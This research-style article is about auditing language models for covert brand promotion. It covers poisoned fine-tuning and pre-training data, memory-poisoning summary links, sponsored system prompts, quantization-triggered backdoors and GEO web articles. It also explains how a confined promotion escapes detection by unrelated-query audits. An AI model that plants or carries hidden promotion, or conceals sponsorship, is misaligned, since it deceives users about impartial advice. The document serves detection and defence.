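# Detecting promotional injection in language models from repeated brand mentions across unrelated queries

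## What promotional injection is and why unrelated queries can reveal it

Promotional injection means planting text or training data so that a language model favours a brand in its answers without readers knowing about the planting. A language model, the program inside a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, produces answers from patterns learned in training and from the text it is given at the time. Promotion can enter through either.

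Suppose a freelancer asks an assistant how to bill overseas clients, and it recommends a certain invoicing service. The next day she asks for a lentil soup recipe, and the answer ends by saying that the same service can track her grocery spending. A week later, the service appears in a plan for a weekend in Lisbon. Neither of the later requests called for an invoicing service, so something other than the product's merits seems to be causing the mentions. These two answers are much stronger evidence of that than the first, where the service was relevant to her question.

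A genuine recommendation names a brand because the model's ordinary evidence about the products supports that brand for the question. It differs from promotional injection in why the name appears, so the same sentence could be either. A brand may also appear because of baseline brand bias, a preference models show for certain brands, usually well-known ones, even when nobody is known to have planted anything.

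Promotional injection is secret by definition, so a clearly labelled advert doesn't count. The US Federal Trade Commission makes a similar distinction in a 2015 policy quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). Under that policy, advertising that consumers cannot identify as advertising is deceptive if it misleads them into thinking it is independent or impartial.

An auditor can check an assistant by asking it a fixed set of questions, the query panel, and looking in the answers for the brand under suspicion, the target brand. The mention rate is the share of answers that name the brand at least once, and the recommendation rate is the share that present it as something to choose. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, measured both for invented brands planted in web articles. (GEO, or generative engine optimization, is the writing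 of web content so that AI answers will cite or recommend it, by honest or dishonest means.) In the condition with the highest rates, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini named the planted brand in 62.7% of its answers and recommended it in 45.3%, so more than a quarter of the answers that named the brand did not recommend it. A text search can find mentions, but identifying recommendations requires a judge, in this case another run of GPT-5-mini, which Kriplani acknowledges may err. The argument below uses mentions because even a bare mention of the brand is odd in an answer to an unrelated query, such as a request for a soup recipe.

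### Where promotion can enter

In pre-training, the first main stage of training, a developer has the model predict the next word over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The second, fine-tuning, uses a far smaller set of example questions and answers to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Both stages change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Data poisoning means planting examples in either stage to change what the trained model does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text that outsiders leave on ordinary websites survives the filtering on its way into pre-training data. It also cites a 2025 result that as few as 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that is switched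 on by a trigger, such as a word, topic or situation. The share of queries on which a planted behaviour appears is its activation rate. For fine-tuning, *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) points to the contractors who write the example answers as a possible source of poisoned data. There are often thousands of them, working remotely with little supervision. Promotion that gets into the weights is carried into every service built on the model.

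Many assistants also search for documents before they answer. The system gives the model passages from these documents, called the retrieved context, along with the user's question. Someone can therefore plant a promotion without changing the model, by editing a page that the search is likely to find. Kriplani changed one sentence per article so that it mentioned the brand once, without praising it or instructing the model. This kind of promotion can appear in an answer only if the search retrieves the altered page.

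Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, such as a user's preferred tone, current projects and standing instructions. Memory poisoning plants an instruction among those notes. Microsoft's security researchers have found real companies attempting it, and Microsoft describes web buttons that offer an AI summary of a page. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to remember the company as a trusted source. One hypothetical victim in Microsoft's account is a freelancer whose assistant keeps suggesting one invoicing service. She uses the same model as everyone else, so another user asking the same questions would see nothing wrong.

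A system prompt contains the service operator's instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one for a flight-booking assistant, suggesting that it prioritise certain sponsoring airlines. The model then chose between two flights, of which the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so an existing bias towards some airline could not explain the result. Models also commonly failed to mention the sponsorship, and Claude 4.5 Opus left it out 98% of the time in the disclosure test. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that adding a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the preference for sponsors in every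 model, except when the sponsored products were harmful.

Finally, software can add the promotion after the model has finished. *PILA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small separate model that receives the user's question, the completed answer, an advertiser's name and the advertising copy, and rewrites the answer to include the advert. The original model is unchanged and never receives the advert, so an auditor who tested only that model would not find the promotion. The rewriter puts tags around the sponsored passage, which an operator could use to show users a label. Without a label, the promotion reads as part of the answer.

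### Two meanings of "unrelated"

An unrelated query here means a question that someone can answer well without mentioning the target brand or its product category. The soup recipe qualifies, but "How do I get clients to pay on time?" does not, because invoicing software is a sensible suggestion even though the question names no product. Kriplani's test questions leave out the brand, but many of them fall in its field, so they are a weaker filter than questions that meet this definition. Innocent mentions are rare in answers to questions far from the brand, so each mention there is stronger evidence of injection.

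Queries can also be unrelated to one another, which makes it less likely that a single source caused several mentions. Ten rewordings of the soup question are all unrelated to invoicing, but if the assistant searches the web, all ten may retrieve the same food blog, whose author thanks the invoicing service in a footer. The ten mentions would then have one cause and count for little more than one. Queries about a soup, a weekend in Lisbon and a sonnet about rain are unlikely to retrieve the same page. With queries this varied, the auditor can treat the mentions as roughly independent evidence, both given that the model is clean and given that it is not, and multiply their weights.

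Both kinds of distance can be unreliable signs of injection in the same case. If the freelancer once told her assistant that she runs all her spending through that service, the assistant may include the note in its answers about soup and Lisbon even though no one planted it.

### How much one mention weighs

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. Here the hypotheses are that a model has a promotional injection and that it is clean. In an invented example, an injected model names a brand in 60% of its answers to questions about invoicing, which are relevant to the brand, and a clean model does so in 40%. A mention in one of these answers has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. On unrelated questions, such as those about soup, the rates are 2% and 0.1%, so the ratio is 20. Although the injected model rarely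 names the brand in answers to unrelated questions, one such mention is stronger evidence of injection than seven mentions in answers about invoicing, which have a combined ratio of about 17 (1.5 multiplied by itself seven times).

What the auditor should conclude depends also on the prior odds, the odds of an injection before looking at any answers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

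If the prior odds of promotional injection are 1 to 1,000, one mention of the brand in response to an unrelated question raises them to 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, perhaps because the user remembers clicking a summary button on the company's own site, the same mention raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%.

Each unrelated answer that doesn't mention the brand has a ratio of 98/99.9, slightly below one, so many such answers together lower the combined ratio substantially. An auditor who asks a hundred questions and reports only the three answers that mention the brand would claim a ratio of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, but all hundred answers together give about 1,240. The table gives the probability of an injection after 100 unrelated questions, still with the invented rates.

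| Answers naming the brand, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 1 to 100 | Prior odds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 2 | 61 | 5.7% | 38% | 86% |
| 3 | 1,240 | 55% | 93% | 99% |

A single stray mention in a hundred answers is thus weak evidence unless the auditor already had reason to suspect injection. This assumes that the auditor chose the target brand before reading the answers, which is important for formal significance tests.

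Each brand mention in answer to a relevant question is weak evidence of injection, but such mentions are frequent. An auditor who knew for certain that the clean rate was 40% would learn about twice as much from each relevant question as from each unrelated one. In practice, the auditor has to estimate the clean rate from a reference model believed to be free of the suspected injection, and baseline brand bias can differ between models. If a clean version of the audited model would name the brand 60% of the time anyway, the ratio falls to 1 and the mentions provide no evidence, however many there are. With unrelated questions, the estimate can be off by a much larger factor. If the true clean rate is 0.5%, five times the assumed figure, the ratio is still 4. This tolerance for error is a stronger reason to use unrelated questions than the ratio of 20 itself.

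Chaudhari and colleagues measured such rates for a fictitious company, "Gibble". They planted adverts for it in one model's fine-tuning data, then trained a smaller "student" model on that model's answers. On tasks absent from both models' fine-tuning data, the clean versions produced the advert in 0% of answers, the poisoned first model in 5.6% and its student in 33.4%. Each rate comes from 500 test answers, and zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate as high as roughly 0.6%. Cautiously, then, the poisoned rate is at least about 9 times the clean rate for the first model and 56 times for the student, which is broadly similar to the invented ratio of 20. But Gibble is absent from a clean model's training data, whereas a clean model will sometimes mention a real invoicing service with a large marketing budget.

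### What the inference leaves open

Detecting a pattern means showing that a brand appears more often than it would in a clean model's answers. Attributing it means finding out which entry point the name came through, and whether anyone planted it at all. The ratio of 20 supports only detection, because it compares injection only with a clean model. Suppose a programming fault inserts the invoicing service's name into 2% of answers. The soup and Lisbon mentions are as likely under this fault as under an injection, so the ratio between the two explanations is 1, and even a thousand more mentions would not help the auditor decide between them.

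A similar case occurred on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. TechRadar's *'This is horrific': GitHub kills Copilot pull-request ads after user backlash* describes more than 11,000 proposed code changes that carried similar promotional lines from Copilot, the site's AI assistant. This is very extensive repetition across unrelated work, but the count alone doesn't show how the lines got there. Windows Central reported a better clue, a hidden marker in the text of those pages that labelled the lines as Copilot "tips". The marker suggests that the lines were a separate block of text pasted in alongside the model's own writing.

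The other gap is worse for the method because it leaves no pattern to explain. Someone planting a promotion can confine it to questions where it might sell something, which is presumably where most advertisers would want it. Chaudhari and colleagues did this in a second version of their experiment, planting adverts only in summaries of product reviews. The student model then promoted Gibble in 76.9% of such summaries and in 0% of its answers on every other task they tested. This version used 25 poisoned examples, compared with 50 for the version that spread. An auditor who asked that model a hundred unrelated questions would get the result in the top row of the table and grow more confident that the model was clean. But that row is valid only for an injection that spreads. If the injection is confined, an answer about soup that doesn't mention the brand has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the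 auditor still has to rely on the invoicing questions, for which the clean rate is unknown.

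## Reported cases in products people use

Most of the five cases below came to light because somebody noticed an odd sentence or looked somewhere other than the model's answers. None was found by an auditor putting a panel of questions to a model. The cases are still a useful test of the method because someone, usually the company concerned, has since commented on the cause of each. One can therefore ask what an auditor who didn't know the cause would have learned by counting brand mentions.

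### Copilot's tips on GitHub

In March 2026, a colleague of Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, asked Copilot to correct a typo in a GitHub pull request, a page where programmers propose code changes for colleagues to review. Copilot corrected the typo and added a sentence to the pull request's description recommending Raycast, another company's launcher for Mac and Windows, as a way to start Copilot tasks. According to TechSpot (2026), Manson first suspected corrupted training data, an experiment in prompt injection (planting text that a model will obey as an instruction) or a stunt by Raycast. These guesses were sensible given only the output, but none appears to have been right.

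Within hours, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, started by pavo-etc, searched GitHub for the hidden marker that accompanied the Raycast sentence and found about 1.5 million instances. The marker also accompanied other tips, some of which suggested connecting Copilot to the project-management tools Jira or Linear, and others sending it tasks from Slack or Teams. The same commenter dated the practice to May 2025. The Raycast sentence appeared about 11,000 times, less than 1% of the total. Its link led to GitHub's documentation, and GitHub's *Start and track Copilot coding agent tasks from Raycast* (2025) confirms that the integration it described was real.

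GitHub's staff gave two different explanations for the tips. Martin Woodward, its vice president of developer relations, told Windows Latest (2026) that a "programming logic issue" had made a tip appear in the wrong context, and that GitHub had no plans for advertising. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, said it had intended the tips only for pull requests that Copilot created. The problem began when a new feature let people call Copilot into pull requests that humans had written. But Tim Rogers of the Copilot team wrote on Hacker News that the team had been including tips to teach developers new uses of the agent, and that "this was the wrong judgement call" (heise online, *Advertisement or tip?*).

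The two statements are compatible if the tips were deliberate and only their appearance in other people's pull requests was an accident. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) suggests that GitHub's staff knew about the feature, since GitHub could switch the tips off entirely. Raycast denied any co-marketing partnership with Microsoft, according to Notebookcheck's *More than 11,000 GitHub projects affected*, and a Raycast employee wrote on Hacker News that the company had learned of the tips from that discussion.

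An auditor counting mentions of Raycast would have been right to flag them, because the name kept appearing in unrelated projects, but identifying the source would have been harder. Raycast looked like the beneficiary, and several people on Hacker News suspected its software, one of them because the same sentence had appeared on GitLab, a rival of GitHub. Another user replied that the GitLab example was tagged "imported" and had presumably been copied from GitHub with the rest of the project. The tips that users quoted all mentioned Copilot, a name that would not seem out of place in Copilot's own output. If separate software inserted the tips, testing the underlying model alone would not have detected them.

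In December 2025, ChatGPT suggested Peloton, the exercise-bike company, in an unrelated chat. OpenAI said that the suggestion involved no payment. The likelihood ratio of 20 from the earlier invented example doesn't apply here, because nobody had picked Peloton in advance and the chat attracted attention because it looked odd. If a clean model mentioned a stray brand in one chat in a million, ten million chats would still contain about ten such mentions. The lack of payment doesn't establish the cause either, since GitHub's staff wrote the Raycast tip even though Raycast's denial suggests that nobody paid for it.

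### A recurring word with no promoter

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, a much fuller account of a repeated word, using internal figures that outsiders cannot check. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when references to creatures jumped again and a second analysis showed where they clustered.

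Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could choose for the assistant, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI compared attempts at the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the attempts with those words.

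OpenAI had applied that reward only in the Nerdy setting, but as mentions of goblins increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's proposed explanation is a loop in which rewarded answers contained the word, some of the model's answers became fine-tuning examples, and training on those examples made the word more common everywhere. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. That model launched without a Nerdy personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. By then OpenAI had retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

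If the word had been the name of an invoicing service, this would have looked very much like promotional injection, with a brand appearing in answers where nobody wanted it, and more often with newer models. Counting mentions would have detected it, and OpenAI's 175% figure comes from such a count, with the period before the launch as the reference. But OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so it is hard to say how many questions an outside auditor would have needed. A rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers would also be 175%, and an auditor who asked a hundred questions would almost certainly see no mentions. An auditor who used GPT-5.4 as the reference model for GPT-5.5 would also have underestimated how much GPT-5.5 overused the word, because GPT-5.4 already overused it. Someone also has to read the matches. When OpenAI looked for related words, it added "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and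 "pigeon" to the list but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The spread of the goblins is mildly encouraging for anyone who uses unrelated queries to detect promotion. OpenAI's reward was narrow, but its effect spread more widely, so a promotion that an advertiser tried to confine to profitable questions might spread too. This is only a possibility, because the training methods differ and OpenAI wasn't trying to contain a habit that it didn't know it was creating. The adverts that Chaudhari and colleagues confined to summaries of product reviews never appeared on the other tasks they tested.

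### The invented wristband

The Apollo-9 case involved deliberate planting, but it was somewhat artificial because a television programme arranged it. Every 15 March, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV airs a gala exposing businesses that cheat consumers. For the 2026 edition, an industry insider showed reporters how GEO can work. He bought software called Liqing GEO on a shopping site, made up a fitness wristband called Apollo-9, and entered a specification that included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented user feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry.

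Reports disagree about how quickly the articles took effect. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, wrote that two models began recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles appeared. Caixin Global reported that it took days. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, reported that one chatbot recommended the product soon after the articles appeared and that several platforms did so "without prompting" three days later.

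CCTV's own text, which the news site Huanqiu carried as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, resolves most of the disagreement. The insider ran two tests. In the first, he published two articles, waited two hours and asked one model what the Apollo-9 was like. The answer repeated the invented features and concluded that the wristband would suit older people and health enthusiasts. In the second, he published eleven more articles over three days: eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. He then asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product, and two models placed the Apollo-9 high on their lists. Cheng's account wrongly applies the two-hour timing of the first test to the result of the second. "Without prompting" is also too strong, because the insider did ask for wristband recommendations.

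Poisoned training data cannot plausibly explain the two-hour test, because a developer would have had to collect the articles, train a model on them and release it within two hours. CCTV's text also contains more direct evidence. The source behind the answer was one of the articles that the insider had posted that morning, so the system had evidently searched the web and placed the article in its retrieved context. Many reports nevertheless describe the affair as poisoned data. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) gives both timings correctly and calls the technique "data poisoning". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents, which includes an AI-generated entry from the day before the broadcast. That entry, *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), states that marketing firms use GEO to poison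 "AI training data".

The evidence is thinner for the three-day test. CCTV's text doesn't give the sources behind the two recommendations, and three days is less clearly too short for some kind of retraining. Retrieval is still much more likely, because the insider had just seen it work with articles from the same program. The head of one GEO company told CCTV that he has to keep publishing articles to hold a client's ranking, which retrieval would also explain, although he has an obvious commercial reason to say so. Cheng reported that Alibaba responded that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That could be true of any model in the demonstration, since a false article can mislead a model without impairing its reasoning. ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. CCTV's text doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check either reply against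 it. The articles might also end up in a later model's training data, but the demonstration was over long before that could matter.

Counting mentions in the two-hour test would have told an auditor nothing, because the question named the product and almost any answer would repeat the name. The question about wristbands is far better. The Apollo-9 wristband in the articles didn't exist, so a clean model should almost never recommend one, and a single recommendation is strong evidence of planted text even though the question is about wristbands. A single recommendation of a real brand would be weaker evidence, because a clean model might also recommend it. Unrelated questions would probably not have revealed the planted text at all, since a search for a soup recipe is unlikely to retrieve a wristband review. Two questions are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, so controlled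 experiments with planted web pages are more informative.

The broadcast led to announcements more quickly than to legal changes. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026), another AI-generated entry, reported that the China Advertising Association and platforms including Xiaohongshu were starting work on standards and enforcement. Two days after the broadcast, Cheng noted that China had no GEO-specific regulations. In August, Caixin Global reported that existing law still did not settle what counts as GEO abuse, who is liable for it or what the penalties are. By then, Tencent's Yuanbao assistant had several layers of filtering, and Alibaba had an experimental fact-checking feature in Qwen. GEO services were sold openly at the time of the broadcast, and China Media Project cites prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $500 to $4,800)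 for three months.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported on real businesses promoting themselves to real users through AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed emailed web links to AI assistants and found 50 different prompts written to plant a promotional note in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including a security vendor. The evidence comes from the links and includes little about the assistants' answers.

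The request behind a summary button is written into the web address, after a code such as "?q=". In the cases Microsoft describes, the assistant processes it as soon as the user clicks. The most aggressive prompts added whole paragraphs of marketing copy listing a product's features. Companies don't need any expertise to do this, because free tools such as CiteMET provide ready-made code for the buttons. Microsoft traced the trend to such tools and found marketers promoting the idea as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimization, means getting pages to rank well in web searches).

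Because the instruction is in the link's address, a security team can find it by collecting links to the assistants' sites, decoding the text in each address, and searching for words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" or "cite". Microsoft published searches of this kind for emails, Teams messages, and records of clicked links. The click records are probably the most useful, because they show whose saved memories to inspect. But a keyword search would flag an innocent link that asks an assistant to "summarise this page and cite your sources", and would miss one that says "from now on, prefer this site".

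A matching link shows that somebody attempted memory poisoning. For the attempt to succeed, the user has to click, the assistant has to save the note, and the note has to change a later answer. Microsoft illustrates the saving step with a made-up website and gives no figures for how often real users' answers changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The 50 prompts are therefore good evidence that companies are trying this, but they give little indication of how much biased advice people have received.

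Counting brand mentions would probably have missed nearly all of these notes. Each note affects only the user who clicked, so an auditor with a new account would not see its effects. Most of the prompts that Microsoft quotes also ask the assistant to treat a site as an authority, which might change the sources it cites without adding a product to the answer. Several are limited to one subject, such as a prompt that asks the assistant to remember a financial blog as the go-to source for cryptocurrency and finance. There is little reason for that to affect an answer about cooking. A user who suspects such a note can look for it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, lists its saved memories in the settings, where the user can delete them one by one.

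### Which cases reach the public

In three of the five cases (Copilot, Peloton and the goblins), people noticed something in the product's output, and nobody has shown that an outside promoter was involved. Of the two cases with outside promoters, one was found because an insider demonstrated the trick and the other because Microsoft went looking for links. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the split makes sense because accidents aren't designed to escape notice. A fault in GitHub's software can put Raycast into a typo correction, where it looks absurd, whereas a promotion that appears only in answers to relevant questions looks ordinary.

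Repetition is also easier for outsiders to detect when the text is public. Many pull requests on GitHub are open to anyone, so strangers could find 11,000 copies of a sentence with an ordinary search. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so only OpenAI could have calculated the share of goblin mentions that came from the Nerdy personality. If an assistant recommended the same invoicing service in 11,000 private chats about invoicing, each freelancer would see one plausible suggestion, and nobody outside the company could count them all.

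The public cases are therefore a biased sample, and they can't show how common promotional injection is. None of the five involves an outsider who poisoned a deployed model's training data to sell a product, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Users would be very unlikely to report a promotion that appeared only where the brand was a sensible answer.

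## Experiments that plant promotion in training data

The evidence on promotion planted in training data comes from experiments rather than reported cases. Researchers who plant a promotion know what they planted and can train a clean copy of the model for comparison, which an outside auditor usually can't do. In their experiments, the planted promotion appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, appeared only on one topic, appeared only after a trigger, or changed the model's preference between two rival brands. A panel of unrelated queries would be a good test for the first kind but nearly useless for the other three.

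The experiments from 2023 and 2024 are dated because they used models far weaker than current ones. They still matter here because together they produced all four patterns, and later researchers built on their methods.

### Mentions everywhere

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), researchers took 52,000 example questions and answers and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers with ones that still answered the questions but mentioned McDonald's. A separate language model wrote the replacements, a method the researchers called AutoPoison. They fine-tuned three of Meta's OPT models on this data, then gave them about 15,000 questions from a different collection and counted the answers that named McDonald's. Models trained on more poisoned answers mentioned McDonald's more often, and the effect was strongest in the largest model, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

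A poisoned model's answers were odd in ways that would help an auditor. It suggested a McDonald's theme when asked for ideas for a fun dinner party, and it listed McDonald's first, above Ikea, when asked for Sweden's most famous companies. When asked for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's "is a terrible fast food chain". The replacement answers only had to contain the name, so it isn't surprising that the model sometimes mentioned it unfavorably.

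Chaudhari and colleagues measured more carefully how far such promotion spreads. They fine-tuned their teacher model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The 50 examples with Gibble adverts came from ten other tasks. On new questions from those ten tasks, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its answers. The 5.6% rate came from 50 further tasks on which neither model had trained.

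The student had only 2 billion parameters, and it advertised on those 50 tasks at six times the teacher's rate. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as amplification and call it surprising. A likely cause is the difference in how much advertising each model was trained on. Adverts made up 0.5% of the teacher's fine-tuning data. The student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, all from the ten tasks on which the teacher advertised about 69% of the time, so roughly 3,500 of them must have contained an advert. If so, a student trained on the teacher's answers to a broader mix of questions, which would contain fewer adverts, might not advertise more than the teacher.

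The adverts followed the subject of the question. After finding two numbers that add up to 53, both models recommended a spreadsheet called Gibble Sheets. After a passage about Palestinians stranded between Iraq and Jordan, the teacher suggested Gibble Search for background reading. Gibble's imaginary product range is much like Google's, and such a firm has something to offer in almost any conversation. An invoicing service is relevant to fewer conversations, so its adverts might spread less. But the model that AutoPoison had altered included McDonald's in a list of cologne ideas.

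A panel of unrelated queries would probably catch this kind of promotion. If each of a hundred questions has a 5.6% chance of producing an advert, at least three adverts will appear about 92% of the time. But the rate varied between teacher models. When Chaudhari and colleagues used Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the teacher, it advertised in only 1.6% of answers on unseen tasks, which lowers the chance of at least three adverts in a hundred answers to about 22%. The students of these teachers still had rates between 38% and 47%. An auditor who suspects a large model might therefore benefit from testing smaller models trained on its answers, if any exist. Ordinary quality checks would not replace these tests, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on a standard test of general knowledge.

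### Mentions on one topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a topic as the trigger. When the topic came up, the poisoned model answered as though someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's question. The researchers planted opinions rather than brand names, but one of their topics was a company, OpenAI. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant built on Meta's Llama, after replacing 520 of its 52,000 training examples with ones whose answers took a negative view of OpenAI. The share of Alpaca's answers about OpenAI that ChatGPT judged negative rose from 6% to 72%.

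They also asked about nine other organisations to see whether the hostility had spread. DeepMind's figure changed most, rising from 6.2% to 11.5%, and no other figure changed by more than 2.5 points. Each figure comes from about 200 answers, so even the DeepMind result could be chance, particularly as it is the largest of nine changes.

The experiment more relevant to promotion planted favourable views of OpenAI. The share of positive answers rose only from 82% to 97%, because a clean Alpaca was already complimentary. A positive answer about OpenAI therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 12 for a negative answer in the hostile version. Planting praise for a company that people already like can change the answers very little, so an auditor would have to know the clean rate quite precisely to notice.

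The confined version of the Gibble experiment produced even less evidence of promotion outside the target task. Randomly chosen tasks might have had nothing in common with product reviews, so Chaudhari and colleagues also tested similar ones, such as summarising articles and film reviews, and judging whether a product review was positive. The advert never appeared in any of these tasks. Tripling the amount of poison raised the advert rate on the target task above 80% but still produced no adverts on other tasks. The only exception they reported was a Qwen2 student trained on a Gemma teacher's answers, which included an advert in 0.2% of its answers on other tasks.

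Planted behaviours aren't always contained this well. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues planted a harmless line of code in answers to Python questions, and the line also appeared in 3% of answers about Java. The table compares how far the planted behaviours spread.

| What the researchers planted | Rate where they planted it | Where else they looked | Rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibble adverts in ten tasks (teacher) | 69.2% | 50 tasks new to both models | 5.6% |
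| Gibble adverts in ten tasks (student) | 73.6% | The same 50 tasks | 33.4% |
| Gibble adverts in product-review summaries (student) | 76.9% | Other tasks, including closely related ones | 0% |
| A line of code in Python answers | 39.6% | Java answers | 3.0% |
| Negative views of OpenAI | 72.0% (clean model: 6.0%) | Nine other organisations | At most 5.3 points above the clean model |

Whether planted promotion spreads to new tasks seems to depend more on the variety of the poisoned examples than on their number. Fifty Gibble adverts scattered over ten tasks led the model to promote Gibble in new tasks, while 75 adverts in one task led it to promote Gibble only in that task. Whoever plants the promotion can therefore largely choose whether it spreads.

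Keeping a planted promotion narrow makes it more effective as well as harder to notice. Yan and colleagues compared their method with AutoPoison, which spreads its altered answers over randomly chosen questions. With 1% of the data poisoned, AutoPoison raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI to 34.5%, less than half of what the concentrated examples achieved. An advertiser who can slip only a few hundred examples into someone's training data therefore gets a larger effect by putting them all in the kinds of questions potential customers ask. Unrelated queries miss this kind of promotion, which takes the fewest examples to plant.

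Even with the 0.2% leak, a set of a hundred unrelated questions would produce at least one Gibble advert less than a fifth of the time. An auditor has a much better chance with questions from the target brand's market. A single request to summarise a product review would have exposed the Gibble student three times out of four. With a real brand, the auditor would also need to know how often a clean model mentions it.

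### Mentions only after a trigger

A trigger can also be unrelated to the product, such as a rare word. An auditor who doesn't know the word would get clean answers from any panel of queries, whether or not they relate to the product. But a rare trigger makes little sense for advertising, because ordinary customers won't type it either. If the trigger is a word that customers do type, such as "invoice", the promotion is in effect confined to a topic.

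Rare triggers may also be lost before pre-training, because some developers first have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested how often planted text survives rewriting by GPT-4o-mini. An artificial trigger string survived in 6.7% of the documents, while a plain claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

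The more worrying triggers depend on how people run a model rather than what they ask it. Many people who download a model compress it to fit on an ordinary computer. The usual technique, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Two slightly different weights can round to the same value, just as 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3, so two models that behave differently can become identical once compressed. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues used this to build models that behaved well as downloaded but badly after compression. One of their coding models wrote secure code 82.6% of the time before compression and 2.8% of the time after one common kind of compression. They also tried the attack with planted content, and their example is again a model that promotes McDonald's.

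An auditor who tested only the full-precision model would find nothing wrong, however many questions the panel contained. Testing the compressed copy could reveal the promotion, at least if it were the kind that spreads to unrelated questions. The auditor could compare the copy's answers with those of the full-precision model, which is an almost perfect reference. Ordinary compression changes a model's answers slightly, but there is no obvious reason for it to add mentions of a hamburger chain. The comparison would also work for questions about restaurants, since both versions should have the same baseline brand bias.

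This attack mainly endangers people who download models and compress them themselves. Someone who uses ChatGPT through a website never handles the weights, and Egashira and colleagues assume that the attacker uploads a doctored model to a public site such as Hugging Face.

### A changed choice between two rivals

Planting adverts in fine-tuning data requires some access to the people or files that supply it, but anyone can leave a comment on a web page that may end up in pre-training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how many such comments would reach a model. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting comments in those sections. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text from the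 page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. Together, these rates imply that planted comments would reach the training data through about 0.13% of all pages.

That share is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters the researchers used. The estimate is probably too high for an automated commenter, since fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted posts from people without an account. Buying ordinary web adverts would not get promotional text into the training data, because the adverts load only when a browser displays the page. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages and found no text adverts.

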